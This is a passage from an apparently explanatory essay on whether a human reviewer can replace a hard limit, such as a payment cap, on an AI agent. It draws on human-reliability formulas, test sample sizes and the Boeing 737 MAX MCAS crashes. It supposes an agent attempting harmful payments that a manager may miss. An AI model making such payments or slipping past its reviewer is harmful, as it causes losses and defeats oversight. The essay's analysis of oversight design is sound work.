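One in ten is the most credit a response can get, and Bridges and colleagues give none if the estimated failure rate is above 0.1. Their method starts with an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it for poor conditions and lack of practice. An operator who practices a response once a year, under otherwise good conditions, has an estimated failure rate of about 0.02. Working 12-hour days multiplies that by five, to 0.11, so the company can no longer claim credit for the response.

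In the same formula, practice lowers the estimated error rate up to about 650 responses a year, after which the rate rises again. For someone who responds 100 times on each of 250 working days, the rate is 0.2, which is too high to earn any credit. Bridges and colleagues developed the formula for plant alarms, so this result is at most a hint about approval prompts, but it is consistent with Turan's model.

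They prefer direct tests to formulas. At three companies, supervisors and others handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. The operators passed all 98 tests, taking two to seven minutes on average when they had at least ten minutes to respond. The results are encouraging, but the card told the operators about the alarm, so the tests did not measure whether they would have noticed it. The simulator exercises at Indian Point had the same weakness.

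Some of the samples were also very small, with only five tests for each of four alarms. An operator who fails 45% of the time would still pass five tests in a row about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a response fails less than one time in ten, a company needs 29 successes in a row. To show with the same confidence that a manager catches at least 95% of forged invoices, and so matches the cap in the example, the company would have to plant 59 forgeries and the manager would have to catch them all. That is a lot of work, but without it the company does not know whether the manager is good enough to replace the cap.

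### How Boeing relied on an assumed pilot response

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an untested assumption about people can justify leaving out redundancy. The plane's MCAS software automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer in the tail to push the nose down when the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Two sensors measured that angle, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS.

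According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a mistaken MCAS activation, so it classified the hazard as "major". A hazard's category determines how reliable the design has to be. A single device can usually meet the target for a major hazard, while the two more serious categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", usually require redundant parts.

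AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that, after the first of two fatal crashes, Indonesian investigators found that MCAS's "reliance on a single sensor was deemed appropriate" because of incorrect assumptions about the crew's response and an incomplete review of other effects in the cockpit. This is good evidence of control substitution, in this case by relying on the crew instead of building a safeguard. A design document in which Boeing gave the same reason would be stronger evidence than the investigators' conclusion.

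Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move only a little more than one degree. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a report by a panel of aviation regulators, traced the four-second figure to official guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

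Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabilizer moved, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading also triggers.

On October 29, 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the automatic movement and landed safely. The right response was feasible but not reliable, in the terms the US nuclear regulator uses for nuclear plant operators.

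The pilots would also have failed the independence test. Boeing treated them as a separate safeguard in its analysis, but one faulty sensor both activated MCAS and set off other warnings that made the pilots less likely to recognize the problem and correct it.

The single sensor was one of several causes. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including missing maintenance records and poor communication between the pilots, and an investigator said all nine had to happen together, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing still held after the crash that "appropriate flight crew action" would save the aircraft. Boeing did not end MCAS's reliance on a single sensor until the redesign that US regulators approved in 2020.

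### When the sums favor replacement

A limit is worth its cost if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking useful work. When there is already a reviewer, only the harm that the reviewer would miss counts in the limit's favor:

yearly value of a limit = harmful actions it stops × reviewer's miss rate for those actions × average loss

The payment cap stops 9.5 harmful payments a year, averaging $60,000 each, and the manager would miss half of them. The cap therefore prevents $285,000 a year in losses that the manager would not. If it also blocks 15 genuine invoices a year, and each costs $100 in staff time and late fees, the company loses $1,500 a year to these delays and should keep the cap.

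Suppose the company also forbids the agent to pay anyone at weekends. This rule stops one harmful payment every ten years, with an average loss of $5,000, but the manager would catch half of those payments anyway, so the rule saves $250 a year. If it delays 300 genuine payments a year at a cost of $20 each, it costs $6,000 a year. The company should drop the rule and let the manager approve weekend payments. The decision is easy partly because the daily cap still limits the damage if the manager makes a mistake.

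Replacing a limit with a reviewer can also make sense when wrongly blocking an action is dangerous or very expensive. Bridges and colleagues favor a human response to some alarms because a person can recognize a false one and avoid shutting down a plant. Uber had a similar reason to fear needless braking. The calculation should therefore include the harm from false alarms as well as the harm from delays. The person still needs enough time to tell a false alarm from a real one, which Uber's operator did not have.

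A reviewer may also catch so much harm that little remains for the limit to prevent. If the manager caught 95% of large forgeries, the cap would be worth $28,500 a year instead of $285,000. Removing it would still multiply the number of harmful payments by 20, but from a much lower starting point. With fewer attempted forgeries or more blocked invoices, the company might reasonably accept that increase.

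The number of harmful attempts is usually the least certain figure, because a company may never have seen one. The company can calculate how rare attempts must be for the cap to cost more than it saves. If the manager catches half of the harmful payments, the cap pays for itself when the agent attempts at least one every 19 years. If the manager catches 95%, that threshold rises to about one every two years. A company that is confident its agent makes fewer attempts than the threshold could save money on average by removing the cap, provided it could afford to lose everything in the account.
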